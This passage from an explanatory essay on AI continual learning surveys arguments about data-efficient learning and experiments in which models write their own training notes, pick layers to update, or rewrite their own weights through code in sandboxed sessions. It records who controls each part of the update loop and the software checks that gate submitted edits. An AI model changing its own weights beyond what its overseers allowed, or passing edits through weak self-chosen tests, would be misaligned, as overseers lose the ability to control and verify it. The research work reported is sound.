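Patel's test would predict the rapid gains in coding and mathematics and the slower gains elsewhere. But code is also unusually plentiful in pretraining data, so the pattern doesn't show that replay caused the difference. Patel also attributes slow progress in computer use to the shortage of visual training data and the space video takes up in the context. He gives no measurements of that progress.

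### Why inefficient learning might be good enough

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel sets out a reason why his own million-fold estimate might not matter. If a person had to read every public repository on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer, nobody would train them. But a company can train a model once and use it in billions of sessions:

cost per use = training cost / number of uses + running cost

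If training a model costs $1 billion and the model serves a billion sessions, training adds $1 to the cost of each session. Suppose training a model to recognise macrophages in one lab's slides costs $100,000, and the lab has 2,000 slides. Training then adds $50 to the cost of each slide, and the lab may have to pay again when it changes its staining method.

Spreading the cost therefore works well for common tasks and badly for local ones. It also doesn't supply missing feedback, since the same trial can't be replayed a thousand times at any price.

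How much this limits AI depends on how much work consists of common tasks. Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic researcher, told Patel in 2025 that companies could easily collect data on white-collar tasks and should expect to automate them within five years, even if AI progress stalled. Patel agrees that training for common tasks is enormously valuable, as AI companies' revenue shows. But he thinks many jobs regularly involve unfamiliar problems, and he would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026. Neither of them measures what share of work consists of common tasks.

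A more ambitious version of the opposing case is that training on enough varied tasks will teach models how to learn. Pretraining on varied text gave models broad common sense without anyone teaching them each fact, and RL on varied tasks might similarly teach them to work out what to do in an unfamiliar setting. A model could then learn a new job in context, with its weights frozen, from as little experience as a person needs, and the bulk data would be needed only once.

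The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores during 2026 is the best evidence that greater capability makes better learning unnecessary, but the games are short and have fixed rules. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), which is optimistic about AI progress overall, still describes generalisation from RL as fairly limited. Patel draws a similar lesson from Amodei's remark that models trained on short contexts may do worse on long ones. He doubts that office exercises can prepare a model to build a company if skill doesn't fully carry over from short tasks to long ones, though he admits that he may be reading too much into the remark.

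Better notes could also make up for some of the shortfall. Mowshowitz suggested starting each session with a selection of Patel's earlier edits, since a few paragraphs of them already improved the model's suggestions. Patel had complained that Claude Code sometimes undid an optimisation after a summary left out the reason for it. Mowshowitz proposed writing the reason in a code comment, as a programmer would.

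On the saxophone example, he pointed out that a user can return a model to the same state as often as they like and give it far more notes than a person could read. He also thought he could eventually program a robot to play almost perfectly. Engineering a player is a different task from learning an instrument, but an employer may not care which method produced the playing.

Mowshowitz also thought Patel was comparing very different investments. Many employees cost more than they bring in for years, and an American doctor needs about twelve years of college, medical school and residency. A hundred hours spent on prompts is little by comparison. In mid-2025, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose reply Mowshowitz quotes, thought ordinary fine-tuning and a little RL would probably solve Patel's podcast problems. He believed companies hadn't made this easy because other weaknesses, such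 as poor performance as agents, usually mattered more. As models overcome those weaknesses, failure to learn on the job may account for a larger share of their remaining errors.

*Prosaic Continual Learning*, a blog post, argues that context and saved memories can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. It imagines a model with a context window of a million tokens, whose tasks each take up half of that. If it does ten tasks a day and saves 1,000 tokens of notes from each, the other half fills up in

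500,000 / (10 × 1,000) = 50 days

By then, the developer may have released a better model that inherits and condenses the notes, and perhaps has a larger context window. The notes would fit by this calculation, but 1,000 tokens may not be enough to hold what a person learns from a task, and a model may not use the notes well. In the tests by Asawa and colleagues, models with access to earlier experience gained little from it.

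Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* considers keeping the full record instead. It suggests that about 40 million tokens might hold several months of work experience, if text and audio are enough. For the 80-layer model in the previous section, the keys and values for that many tokens would take up about 13 terabytes, which would fill the memory of over 160 H100 chips. Epoch AI estimates that eight months of computer use would require 10 billion tokens, or 250 times as many.

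### Whether science needs new weights

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in a discussion of his post *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* that notes can't replace weight updates when work requires new concepts. He imagines a model trained on text without linear algebra or anything that depends on it, then given several linear algebra textbooks in its context. He predicts that the model couldn't develop the subject further or answer difficult questions that go beyond the books.

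His reason is that the concepts build on one another. A reader has to understand matrix multiplication before eigenvectors make sense. A transformer processes each token through a fixed series of layers, and information from earlier tokens can only move to higher layers. If the model works out what a matrix is in layer 60, layer 10 can't use the result when the model processes the next token. An 80-layer model therefore has at most 80 sequential steps to make sense of the books before it produces a token. A student's brain changes over weeks of study, so a sentence that meant nothing to her at first becomes easy to read.

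Another participant in the discussion replied that the model can write down what it has worked out and read it back. Over 10,000 tokens, an 80-layer model could then carry out up to 800,000 steps in sequence. A single token carries little information, but a good explanation can be many tokens long.

Byrnes answers that such notes are just another textbook, because the weights haven't changed and the model still has to understand the notes afresh for each token. The other participant thinks RL could teach a model to write explanations that its own early layers can use quickly, though he agrees that current models are bad at this.

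Byrnes is right that a model can do only a limited number of steps in one pass, but he doesn't show that linear algebra would exceed that limit if the model had the best possible notes. Nobody had run his experiment when he proposed it, and existing evidence is only loosely related. Eyuboglu and colleagues got a model to translate Kalamang using a textbook, but the model had already learned what verbs and suffixes were. Dou and colleagues found that models did particularly badly when they had to discover a law from data. This fits Byrnes's view but doesn't show that frozen weights were the cause.

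Recent gains in mathematics don't settle the question either. Byrnes's claim is about inventing useful new concepts and then building on them, whereas a model can prove a difficult new theorem using concepts it learned in pretraining. The other participant adds that much AI research may not require inventing new concepts, because the field already has well-developed ones and many easy improvements left to find.

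Forethought agrees that models that learn inefficiently will struggle with new concepts. Current models learned about the transformer from millions of tutorials, discussions and pieces of code, and they would learn much less about its replacement from a few papers. But Forethought thinks AI systems could write the missing examples themselves, so it expects the problem to slow progress but not stop it.

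### Practice in the real world

*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that models lack real-world practice, and that better sample efficiency can't replace it. The internet contains actual code, but for tasks like closing an investment deal or negotiating with an armed group, it mostly contains descriptions and advice. Reed compares learning from these to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Even a learner that is a thousand times more efficient needs some relevant data to learn from.

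He doesn't think simulation can fill the gap, because practice in a data centre alone can't show whether a system is getting better at the real task or just at the test. Even in coding, he notes, the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on the benchmark SWE-bench. His title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

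Reed also objects, more speculatively, that some information doesn't exist until people act, an idea he traces to the economist Friedrich Hayek. Millions of customers reveal what they want from a product by buying or ignoring it, and until they do, even a very intelligent simulator would have no record to copy.

Forethought replies that people confuse trained networks with learning algorithms. A network trained on chess plays Go badly, but DeepMind's AlphaZero algorithm can train networks to master either game. Human learning evolved on the savannah but also works for string theory. If AI researchers, human or artificial, found a much more efficient algorithm in a data centre, it would probably work outside the data centre too. An AI would then need only about as much practice at each job as a person does, and companies could collect that much data within months.

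Reed doubts that anyone could develop such an algorithm without a varied set of real problems to test it on. Forethought's examples don't fully resolve his doubt, since AlphaZero's games have exact rules and evolution had the whole world as a test. But Forethought also expects researchers to have some real tasks for checking their progress, and it isn't clear how many they would need.

The two positions are closer than they look, because practice and efficiency work together:

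time to learn = experience needed / (number of copies × experience per copy per day)

As Reed says, a model without any real practice would take forever to master negotiation. That is a good reason to doubt that a model could master it before anyone used it to negotiate. But it doesn't make better learning less valuable, because once the model is in use, how efficiently it learns determines whether it needs twenty negotiations or twenty thousand.

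The formula also shows how a poor learner could keep up. A comment under Patel's December essay points out that tens of thousands of copies could pool their experience. If a model needs 1,000 times as much experience as a person, 10,000 copies could collect it in a tenth of the time the person would take. The comment makes an exception for winning a war, since nobody can send a thousand copies to fight a thousand wars. The macrophage lab has the same problem on a smaller scale, because extra copies of the model don't produce extra slides.

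Patel also expects that once models can learn on the job, they will pool what they learn, which he thinks could make them superhuman quite quickly. But he expects diminishing returns, with the first thousand AI consultants learning much more from their work than the next thousand.

### The forecasts for 2026

Some people at leading AI companies thought continual learning would soon be solved. Transformer reported that Amodei said in August 2025 that there was some evidence the problem was "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, another Anthropic researcher, predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, a post on an AI safety forum, also argued that learning in the weights might be closer than people assumed.

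As of December 2026, the published evidence suggests that Douglas's forecast is too optimistic. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that human-level learning would require a system to collect its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it faces, and absorb new information without overwriting the old. Zhao and colleagues placed two leading agents on the lowest of their five tiers because predefined rules still largely determined what the agents learned. In experiments by O'Neill and colleagues, adding twenty facts to a model's weights considerably lowered its scores on general tests.

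Douglas didn't define "satisfying", so someone who counts learning within a session could point to the progress on ARC-AGI-3. AI companies may also have better methods they haven't published. Amodei's remark is harder to check because he gave no date.

In December 2025, Patel predicted that companies would probably release something in 2026 that they called continual learning. He expected it to be real progress, but thought reaching human level might take another five to ten years. In his earlier essay, he had given even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as well as a person does. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, gave the same odds for the end of 2028, mainly because he expected AI to speed up the research.

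### Observations that would separate the positions

Further gains on coding and mathematics benchmarks would tell us little, because all three positions predict them. Tests in work that developers can't replay would be more useful:

| Observation | What it would support |
|---|---|
| A frozen model with notes improves over six months in an unfamiliar job about as much as a new employee | Greater capability is enough |
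| Many more training environments improve the tasks they cover, but models learn no faster in unfamiliar workplaces | Better learning is needed |
| A new learning algorithm, developed mostly on simulated tasks, masters a real job with as little practice as a person | Better learning was the main thing missing |
| More efficient learners still do badly at a job until their developers have large records of that work | Real-world practice is the main limit |

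The six-month test would need a matched run without notes, and the developer would have to keep the same weights throughout. Otherwise, a new release in the fourth month could make the model better even if it had learned nothing from its first three months on the job.

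## Models that write their own training data or edit their own weights

O'Neill and colleagues found that a model used new facts much better after training on varied examples that another model had written. A model could also write such examples for itself, and developers could train it to write effective ones. Some researchers have gone further and let a model change its own weights by writing code.

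### How SEAL trains a model to write notes

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, built a system called SEAL, which they compare to a student rewriting lecture notes before an exam. For their test on facts, they used Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, and SQuAD, a collection of short passages with questions and answers. One round of training works as follows:

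1. The model reads a passage and lists several things that follow from it. It does this five times, and the researchers call each set of notes a self-edit.
2. For each set, software fine-tunes a LoRA adapter on the passage and the notes.
3. Each adapted model answers questions about the passage without having it in the context.
4. The notes that led to the largest improvement earn a reward of 1, and the other four sets earn 0.
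5. After 50 passages, the software fine-tunes the original model on the rewarded notes, which makes it more likely to write similar ones.

Steps 2 and 5 are separate updates:

θ′ = fine-tune(θ, notes)

change in θ ∝ Σ r × gradient of log p(notes | passage; θ)

Notes with a reward r of 0 drop out of the sum. The software uses the adapted weights θ′ only to test the notes and then discards the weights, so the lasting result of training is a model that writes better notes. The model has to write new notes in every round, because notes that helped an earlier version may not help the current one.

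Two rounds gave these results on questions asked without the passage:

| Training material | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and the model's own notes, before RL | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| The passage and the model's own notes, after RL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

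When the model trained on one passage at a time, adding notes it wrote before RL raised its score by 6.2 points over training on the passage alone, and RL added another 7.3. Part of RL's benefit may come from length, because RL made the notes more detailed, and prompting for longer notes also helped. But RL produced a similar gain even when the model was prompted for longer notes. When the model trained on 200 passages together, RL added only 2.8 points.

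Scoring one set of notes takes 30 to 45 seconds because it requires fine-tuning and testing a model. Two rounds of 50 passages, with five sets of notes per passage, therefore take four to six hours if the tests run one after another. Ordinary RL can often score an answer faster, just by comparing it with a known solution.

The 200 passages came with 974 questions, or about five each. At that rate, the two rounds used roughly 500 labelled questions. After that, the model can write notes on a new passage and train on them without any questions. But people still have to supply questions for the RL stage, so most ordinary text can't be used for it. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions while the passage is still in its context.

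The SEAL paper also tests the method on ARC, Chollet's older benchmark, in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. The model, Llama-3.2-1B, chose from options other researchers had programmed, such as rotating or flipping the grids to make more examples, instead of writing notes. It also set the learning rate and the number of training passes. Its choices led to the right answer in 20% of attempts before RL and 72.5% after. When the model was given the examples only in its context, without training on them, it solved none of the puzzles.

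These percentages come from 40 attempts on eight puzzles, so 72.5% means 29 successes. The researchers picked puzzles that this model could solve with the best available settings. A configuration designed by people succeeded every time, so the model learned to approach a solution that people had already found.

*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that a self-edit could in principle be any program, including one that collects data or rewrites the software around the model. But SEAL and the paper's own version with Qwen3-8B allow only training data and settings, which a fixed procedure turns into weight changes.

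SEAL's reward also doesn't measure whether the model retains earlier knowledge. When Zweiger and colleagues kept each update and went on to the next passage, the model's accuracy on earlier passages gradually declined.

### Choosing which layers to change

Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, made retention part of the reward. In their system, SCoL, a model already trained with SEAL writes the notes in advance, and the learner decides where to store them. It reads a passage and lists up to 10 of its 28 layers. Software then adds LoRA adapters to those layers only and trains them on the notes. The reward is

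accuracy on this passage − λ × average fall in accuracy on earlier passages

Suppose one choice of layers scores 60% on the new passage but lowers scores on earlier passages by 10 points on average, while another scores 55% and doesn't lower any earlier scores. With λ = 1, their rewards are 0.50 and 0.55, so the second choice has the higher reward, but with λ = 0 the first does.

During training, the model proposes ten lists of layers for each passage. The software tries every list and keeps the best update, so the updated model proposes the lists for the next passage. After 50 passages, the software restores the starting weights and trains the model to prefer the better lists to the worse ones. In early experiments, training only on the best lists made the model propose the same few repeatedly.

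After two such rounds, the researchers gave the model 100 new passages, one after another. This time it wrote one list per passage, and the software kept every update.

| Method | Accuracy right after learning a passage | Accuracy on earlier passages at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | 28.2% | 28.2% |
| SEAL's procedure, keeping every update | 13.7% | 1.3% |
| SCoL without the penalty for forgetting | 34.3% | 14.6% |
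| Always the last 10 layers | 28.8% | 20.1% |
| SCoL | 35.4% | 20.5% |

SCoL did far better than SEAL's procedure, but after training on all the passages, its model answered only 20.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 28.2% for a model that had never trained on them. Always updating the last 10 layers retained almost as much as SCoL, so most of the improvement in retention over SEAL came from limiting the updates to certain layers. Letting the model choose the layers helped more with learning the current passage than with retaining earlier ones.

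The layers SCoL chose to change overlapped somewhat with those that had the highest Fisher information for the new passage (45.1%, compared with 35.7% for random choices). SCoL thus tended to change the layers that mattered most for the new material, whereas EWC uses Fisher information to protect weights that matter for old material.

A second version of SCoL needs no labelled questions. It rewards an update for raising the probability of the new text without lowering the probability of earlier text. Wang and colleagues used it to store long documents in the weights, 2,048 tokens at a time. On 40 documents of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, the model then answered 42.3% of questions correctly, compared with 38.0% when it had the whole document in its context, a difference equivalent to fewer than two documents. On 20 longer documents, it scored 37.0% with SCoL and 35.5% with the document in context,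 but 41.5% after training on each whole document at once.

### Changing weights without gradients

In SEAL and SCoL, gradient descent still determines how far each weight moves. Fan, He and colleagues removed gradient descent altogether in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026). They gave Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, a Python session in which it could read and replace its own weights, and blocked any code that computes gradients. Shortly before, Takehi and colleagues had described a much stronger model editing a small model's weights in this way.

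A session starts with the model's graded answers to 256 maths problems. The model can then run code up to 200 times and run itself up to 20 times. It can use those runs to answer practice problems or to read its hidden states, the lists of numbers each layer passes on for every token. The edits apply only to the copy it is testing, so a bad edit does not harm the model's work during the session.

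In one session, each answer could be at most 4,096 tokens long. The model ran out of tokens on 80.5% of its answers, but 96% of those it finished were correct. It concluded that its reasoning was sound and that it had trouble stopping. It then averaged its hidden states at layer 8 over 20 finished answers, did the same for 20 unfinished ones, and took the direction from one average to the other. With u as that direction, scaled to length one, it changed the two matrices through which the layer writes its output:

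W ← W − α u uᵀ W, with α = 0.05

Before the edit, the matrix W turns an input x into the output Wx, and uᵀWx is the component of that output along u. The edit reduces this component by 5% and leaves everything at right angles to u unchanged. If the output were (3, 4) and u were (1, 0), the new output would be (2.85, 4). A rank-1 LoRA adapter could make the same change, but here the edit is calculated from averages with a formula, without any training.

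The model had first tried editing late layers, where finished and unfinished answers differed most, and dropped those edits because they worsened its results. It chose the layer, the examples and the strength of the edit itself. However, the researchers had supplied functions for finding and weakening such a direction, and their instructions recommended looking at unfinished answers first.

### Testing an edit

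The model compares its edited and original weights with a paired test, in which both versions answer the same m problems with the same random seeds. For problem i, let dᵢ be the edited version's share of correct answers minus the original's. Then

estimated gain = average of the dᵢ

standard error = standard deviation of the dᵢ / √m

A difficult problem is difficult for both versions, so most of its difficulty cancels out when they are compared. Some noise remains because the software doesn't reproduce answers exactly, even with the same seed.

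Fan and colleagues' final evaluation used 490 unseen problems, with eight answers to each and a limit of 16,384 tokens. The edit to layer 8 raised accuracy from 57.2% to 58.3%. If the edit had no effect, chance would produce a gain at least this large about 4% of the time.

They then ran eight sessions with an extra safeguard. Before the model submitted an edit, software tested it on 256 reserved problems, and the model could still withdraw it.

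| Session | Edit | Gain on reserved problems | Gain on unseen problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raised a bias by 3 in 7 layers | 2.5 points | 0.5 points |
| 2 | Changed one direction in layer 63 | 6.6 points | 4.0 points |
| 3, 4 and 7 | None kept | – | – |
| 5 and 6 | Changed how fast some layers forget, then withdrew the edit | 0.2 points each | – |
| 8 | Raised the same bias by 0.5 in 48 layers | 2.5 points | 6.6 points |

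Session 8's edit, the most successful, did not use the formula with u. Most layers in this model keep a running summary of earlier text that gradually fades, and the bias affects how quickly it fades. According to the model's own explanation, the edit makes the summary fade faster, so long reasoning gets stuck less often. Session 2 did use the formula, with α = 5. This reverses the chosen component and quadruples its size, rather than only removing it, because an amount c becomes c − 5c = −4c.

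The 6.6-point gain is unlikely to be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from 5.0 to 8.1. But the check on reserved problems didn't distinguish a useful edit from a nearly useless one, because it gave 2.5 points for both session 1 and session 8. That check had a standard error of 1.2 points and used the shorter answer limit of 4,096 tokens.

Fan and colleagues say the accuracy of the model in use only rose over the eight sessions. However, every session started from the original weights, and each submitted edit replaced the one before it. Three edits with different gains would by chance appear in rising order one time in six. If session 8 had come before session 2, the model in use would have become less accurate. The experiment therefore shows that several attempts can produce a good edit, but not that the edits build on one another.

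### More finished answers

An unfinished answer counts as wrong, so accuracy equals the share of answers that finish times the accuracy of the finished ones. The last column below follows from the other two:

| Model | Answers that finish | Correct out of all answers | Correct out of finished answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.4% | 57.2% | 86.1% |
| Session 2's edit | 71.2% | 61.3% | 86.1% |
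| Session 8's edit | 73.9% | 63.8% | 86.3% |

The edited models finished more often, but their finished answers were hardly more accurate. The additional problems they finished were probably harder than average, so their reasoning may have improved slightly even though accuracy stayed at 86%. Still, nearly all the gain looks like better use of ability the model already had.

This could count as learning in the everyday sense, as when a student gets a better mark by learning to hand in exams on time. The change also adds no computation to later answers, unlike a longer prompt or extra attempts. But session 8's edit consists of one number and a choice of layers, so it can't hold the supplier's invoice rule or the melting point of Zorvathine. A fair comparison would be with the original model run by software that makes it give its best answer shortly before the limit, which requires no weight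 changes.

### Smaller models and a damaged copy

Fan and colleagues gave smaller models from the same family the same task and tools. About 90% of the code that the 2B model wrote failed, and the model never ran itself. One of its outputs called it "a text model without actual neural network weights". The 4B model's edits were guesses, such as adding random noise. In all 17 of its paired tests, the edited version solved nothing, but the model kept adding edits until it had changed 240 sets of weights, and it withdrew them only at the end.

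The 9B model also added noise, but it tested its edits only on problems it already got wrong, so the tests couldn't reveal any damage. It submitted its edit, and its accuracy on unseen problems fell from 47.5% to zero.

The researchers conclude that the ability to self-edit emerges with scale. The smaller models clearly used evidence badly, but each had only one complete session on its own weights, with a limit of 16,384 tokens per answer. Under the same limit, the 27B model also withdrew its edit. It succeeded only in sessions with a shorter limit, which allowed more tests, and the smaller models had no such sessions.

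In another experiment, the researchers damaged a copy of each model and asked the undamaged version to repair it. They overwrote eight rows of one matrix in the 27B copy with random numbers 200 times as large as the matrix's usual weights, after which the copy solved no problems.

The 27B model compared the largest weight in each matrix with the matrix's median. One matrix had a weight 1,397 times its median, while no other exceeded 162 times. The model reduced every weight above 15 times the median to that limit, in this matrix and in 19 others it had flagged as possibly damaged. The copy's accuracy rose from zero to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. Repairing only the damaged matrix would have raised it to 55.0%, so the unnecessary changes to the other 19 lowered accuracy considerably.

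The repair also helped with image problems that the model had not used in the session. Accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 7.3% to 70.2%, compared with 84.3% for the undamaged model. The model had made the noise small enough for the rest of the network to work. It had not recovered the lost weights, since the repaired rows did not resemble the originals.

This demonstrates diagnosis well, but the fault was unusually easy to spot. The researchers had tried noise 20 and 60 times the usual size, and the copy stayed about as accurate as before. It broke only when the damage was severe enough to stand out in a simple statistic. Even so, the smaller models failed to repair their own damaged copies.

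### When the edited model makes the next edit

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Recursive Self-Editing*, tested directly whether edits build on one another. In each generation of their system, SelfWrite, the current model answers 500 new maths problems four times each and can read all of its reasoning. In eight separate sessions, it then writes programs that construct small weight edits without using gradients. Software tests each edit on 500 hidden "gate" problems and permanently adds the one with the largest gain, if that gain is above zero. The edited model runs the next generation.

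In their prompt, the researchers suggest a method much like Fan's. It finds the direction that separates the hidden states of wrong answers from those of right ones and weakens it with the same formula.

Over five generations, Qwen3.8-27B's accuracy on the gate problems rose from 73.95% to 76.45%, with successive gains of 1.20, 0.50, 0.10, 0.70 and 0.00 points. On 500 test problems not used to choose edits, accuracy rose from 76.30% to 77.75%. The share of problems that the model solved at least once in four attempts rose from 82.6% to 84.8%.

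The gains accumulated on the gate problems, but the selection rule makes them hard to interpret. Choosing the best of eight edits favours edits that scored well by luck, and all five generations used the same 500 gate problems. Fan's session 1 had an uncertainty of about 1.4 points either way, even with twice as many answers per problem. The uncertainty may be smaller for a different model, but gains of 0.10 or 0.50 points could easily be luck.

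The 1.45-point improvement on the test problems doesn't have this selection problem. However, Zhang and Li report no uncertainty for it and give test scores only for the original and final models, so it is unclear whether anything after the first edit helped on unseen problems.

They also say that the editor improves together with the model it edits. To test this, they would need a matched run in which the original model wrote the edits in every generation. If the original model's edits were just as good, the gains would come from repeated search, and the edited model would be no better at improving itself.

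### Room for a long series of updates

Even useful edits may become harder to add. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied this in models compressed by rounding each weight to one of 16 levels. The researchers store new facts by changing weights only within the small range that still rounds to the same level. Rounding the updated weights again restores the original file, and subtracting the update undoes the edit.

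The researchers choose the facts and use gradient descent to write them into the model's weights. The model carries out no part of the update loop, although the paper's subtitle refers to models that update their own weights. The results still show how a long series of updates can affect a model.

In one series, the model retained 19.3% of what it had learned from its first task after five later updates, or 84.8% if it also rehearsed earlier material. Even with rehearsal, it recalled 31.0% of 3,000 facts when it learned them sequentially, compared with 61.2% when it trained on all of them at once.

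Each update also used up part of the range available to later ones. Liu and colleagues estimated that, in models with 1.7 billion weights, a series of updates could store only 2.3 to 3.4 times as much as its first task, however long it continued. Rounding the updated weights to new levels makes room again, but removes the guarantee that the original file can be restored. Each rounding also lowered the average score on four general tests by about 0.8 points.

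With an 8-billion-weight model, the researchers combined rehearsal with new rounding after every second task. The model kept at least 92.8% of its original recall on earlier tasks but became worse at learning new ones. Over six tasks, recall of the newest task fell from 76% to 38% in one run and from 82% to 45% in another. This is the loss of plasticity that Dohare and colleagues found in much smaller networks.

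### What the models do themselves

In the other four systems, the model carries out different parts of the update loop:

| Part of the loop | SEAL | SCoL | Fan and colleagues | Zhang and Li |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gather | Software supplies passages; the model writes notes | Software supplies passages; a SEAL-trained model writes notes | The model picks from supplied problems | Software draws problems; the model chooses which of its answers to study |
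| Score | Questions with known answers | Questions with known answers, or the probability of the text | Problems with known answers | Problems with known answers |
| Compute the change | Gradient descent; the model picks settings for puzzles | The model picks layers; gradient descent does the rest | The model writes the change | The model writes the change |
| Decide when | After each passage | After each passage | Researchers start a session | Once per generation |
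| Decide whether to keep | A fixed rule selects notes for training | The best of ten in training; every update in use | The model, after a check by software | A fixed rule selects the largest gain |

None of these models decides when to learn or sets the standard for judging its updates. Fan's model has the most control, because it both writes the change and decides whether to submit it.

More control over the loop did not make learning more data-efficient. Fan's model had 3,000 practice problems with answers, including 300 that the software reserved for checks. Zhang and Li used 500 gate problems and 500 new problems in each generation, or 3,000 in all, and the model's programs could also read about 13,000 other problems with their answers. If all eight edits qualified for testing, one generation required grading 20,000 answers, not counting those to the separate test problems, for a gain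 of at most 1.2 points.

SEAL used far fewer labelled examples, roughly 500 questions for facts and 11 puzzles for ARC. SCoL's version with questions used up to 100 passages, about as many as SEAL, and its version for long documents used no labels. SEAL comes closest to reducing the human data needed for later learning, because after its initial training it needs no more labels to learn a new passage. However, each update still trains the learner on many machine-written sentences.

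Other groups have built on SEAL without exactly repeating its main results. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* adapted SEAL's loop to a newer model. Wang and colleagues used SEAL's notes and found much worse forgetting over 100 passages than Zweiger and colleagues had reported, though their set-up was different and they were using the notes as a baseline for their own method. No outside group appears to have replicated SCoL or Liu and colleagues' results. Fan's paper dates from 19 November 2026, so there has been little time to replicate it. Zhang and Li offer some support for the idea that a model can improve slightly by editing its own weights, but they used a different model, problems and procedure.

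## Networks that update themselves while running, and learned update rules

In SEAL and the self-editing experiments, a model's weights change in separate training runs or sessions. Other networks change some of their weights while processing input, after every token or every few hundred tokens. These updates happen automatically as part of the calculation that produces the network's output.

### A memory made of weights

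The simplest memory of this kind is a matrix W that stores pairs of keys and values. As in attention, the network computes a key k and a value v for each token. Multiplying the matrix by a key gives Wk, the value that the memory currently recalls for it. If this differs from v, one gradient step on half the squared error brings it closer:

W ← W − η(Wk − v)kᵀ

This is a form of the delta rule, which Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff published in 1960. After the update, the memory recalls for the same key

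Wk − η(Wk − v)(k · k)

If the key has length one, k · k is 1, so with η = 1 the whole expression equals v, and a single step stores the pair exactly.

The drawback of such a large step appears when the network looks up another key, k₂. The value it recalls for k₂ has shifted by

(k · k₂)(v − Wk)

This is the same interference that lowered the two-weight model's answer to an old input from 1 to 0.5 when the model learned a new one. The more closely two keys point in the same direction, the more storing a value for one changes the value retrieved for the other.

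Keys at right angles to each other don't interfere, but a key of 128 numbers allows only 128 such directions. If the 80-layer model from the section on context windows kept one matrix for each set of keys and values, the matrices would take up about 21 MB, however long the text was. An ordinary cache exceeds that size after 64 tokens. For long texts, the matrices use much less memory than a cache, but they have to lose or blur most of what the model reads.

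### From fast weights to Titans

In the early 1990s, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a slow network that learns by gradient descent to change the weights of a second, fast network as input arrives. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, showed that a simplified form of attention does the same thing. Without the exponential, the output of attention for a query q is

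Σⱼ vⱼ(kⱼ · q) = (Σⱼ vⱼkⱼᵀ)q

The software can therefore add each product vⱼkⱼᵀ to a matrix and throw the key and value away.

Adding a new value doesn't replace the old one, though. Suppose a bookkeeping network stores 1 for a supplier whose invoices need the delivery date, and −1 for one whose invoices need the printed date. If a supplier's rule changes from 1 to −1, adding −1 to the stored 1 leaves 0. The delta rule replaces the old value because, as *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) explains, it writes only the difference between the new value and the one the memory already returns. Schlag and colleagues used a version of this rule in their DeltaNet model, where the slow network also sets η for each token.

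Test-time training layers, which Sun and colleagues introduced in 2024, can replace the matrix with a small neural network. The software still takes gradient steps on the difference between recalled and actual values. *Titans* (2025), from researchers at Google, adds momentum and forgetting:

momentum ← β × momentum − η × gradient
memory ← (1 − α) × memory + momentum

The network computes β, η and α from the input. If the memory already predicts a value well, the gradient is small and the memory changes little, so the gradient measures how surprising the input is. In the paper's own tests, models had to find a number in 16,000 tokens of text. Titans found it 80% of the time with its memory alone and 97% in its best-known design, which adds attention. DeltaNet found it 5% of the time, and an earlier test-time training layer 4%.

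Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) rebuilt Titans independently in *Titans Revisited*, because Google had released no code and the description left important details unclear. The memory also helped in their version. On film recommendations, it raised a ranking score from 0.34 to 0.44, though a standard model reached 0.45. But their texts were at most 512 tokens long, so the experiment doesn't test the original results on long inputs.

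### Whether these layers work as memories

In *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026) reversed the gradient in test-time training layers, so that every update made the layer worse at recalling values from keys. A language model trained from scratch this way reached a perplexity of 16.19, compared with 16.43 with normal updates. Perplexity is the exponential of the model's average loss, so lower is better.

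The tested layers use a loss that falls as the dot product between Wk and v grows, so a normal step adds ηvkᵀ to the matrix W and a reversed step subtracts it. The rest of the network can compensate for the reversal by learning to produce −v instead of v.

Other results are harder to explain if the layers act as a memory. Extra gradient steps during use improved recall inside the layer but made the model's predictions worse. Using keys in place of queries made almost no difference. Liu and colleagues conclude that the layers mix information from earlier tokens, much as linear attention does, rather than look up stored pairs. When they reduced the layers to plain linear attention, perplexity rose only from 16.43 to 16.80.

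The researchers expect their mathematics to cover Titans, which they couldn't test. But Titans uses squared error, and reversing the delta rule makes that error grow as well as changing a sign. With a key of length one and η = 1, a reversed step doubles the error, and repeated steps would make it grow without bound, so it is unclear whether Titans would still work in the same experiment.

Surprise can also be an unreliable guide to what a model should store. *SR-TTT Does Not Learn Retrieval* (2026), which corrects an earlier claim about a related method, found that measured surprise depends on a token's position. The memory has to process some text before its errors are informative.

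### Nested Learning and the Hope model

In the models so far, fixed weights compute the keys and values. Schmidhuber's self-referential weight matrix, from 1993, removes this restriction. *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself* (2022) combines it with the delta rule. Leaving out some scaling, the matrix turns an input x into an output y and everything needed for its own next change:

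(y, k, q, η) = Wx
W ← W + η(Wq − Wk)kᵀ

The matrix W now also produces the target value, v = Wq. People still choose the form of these equations, and ordinary training sets the initial W.

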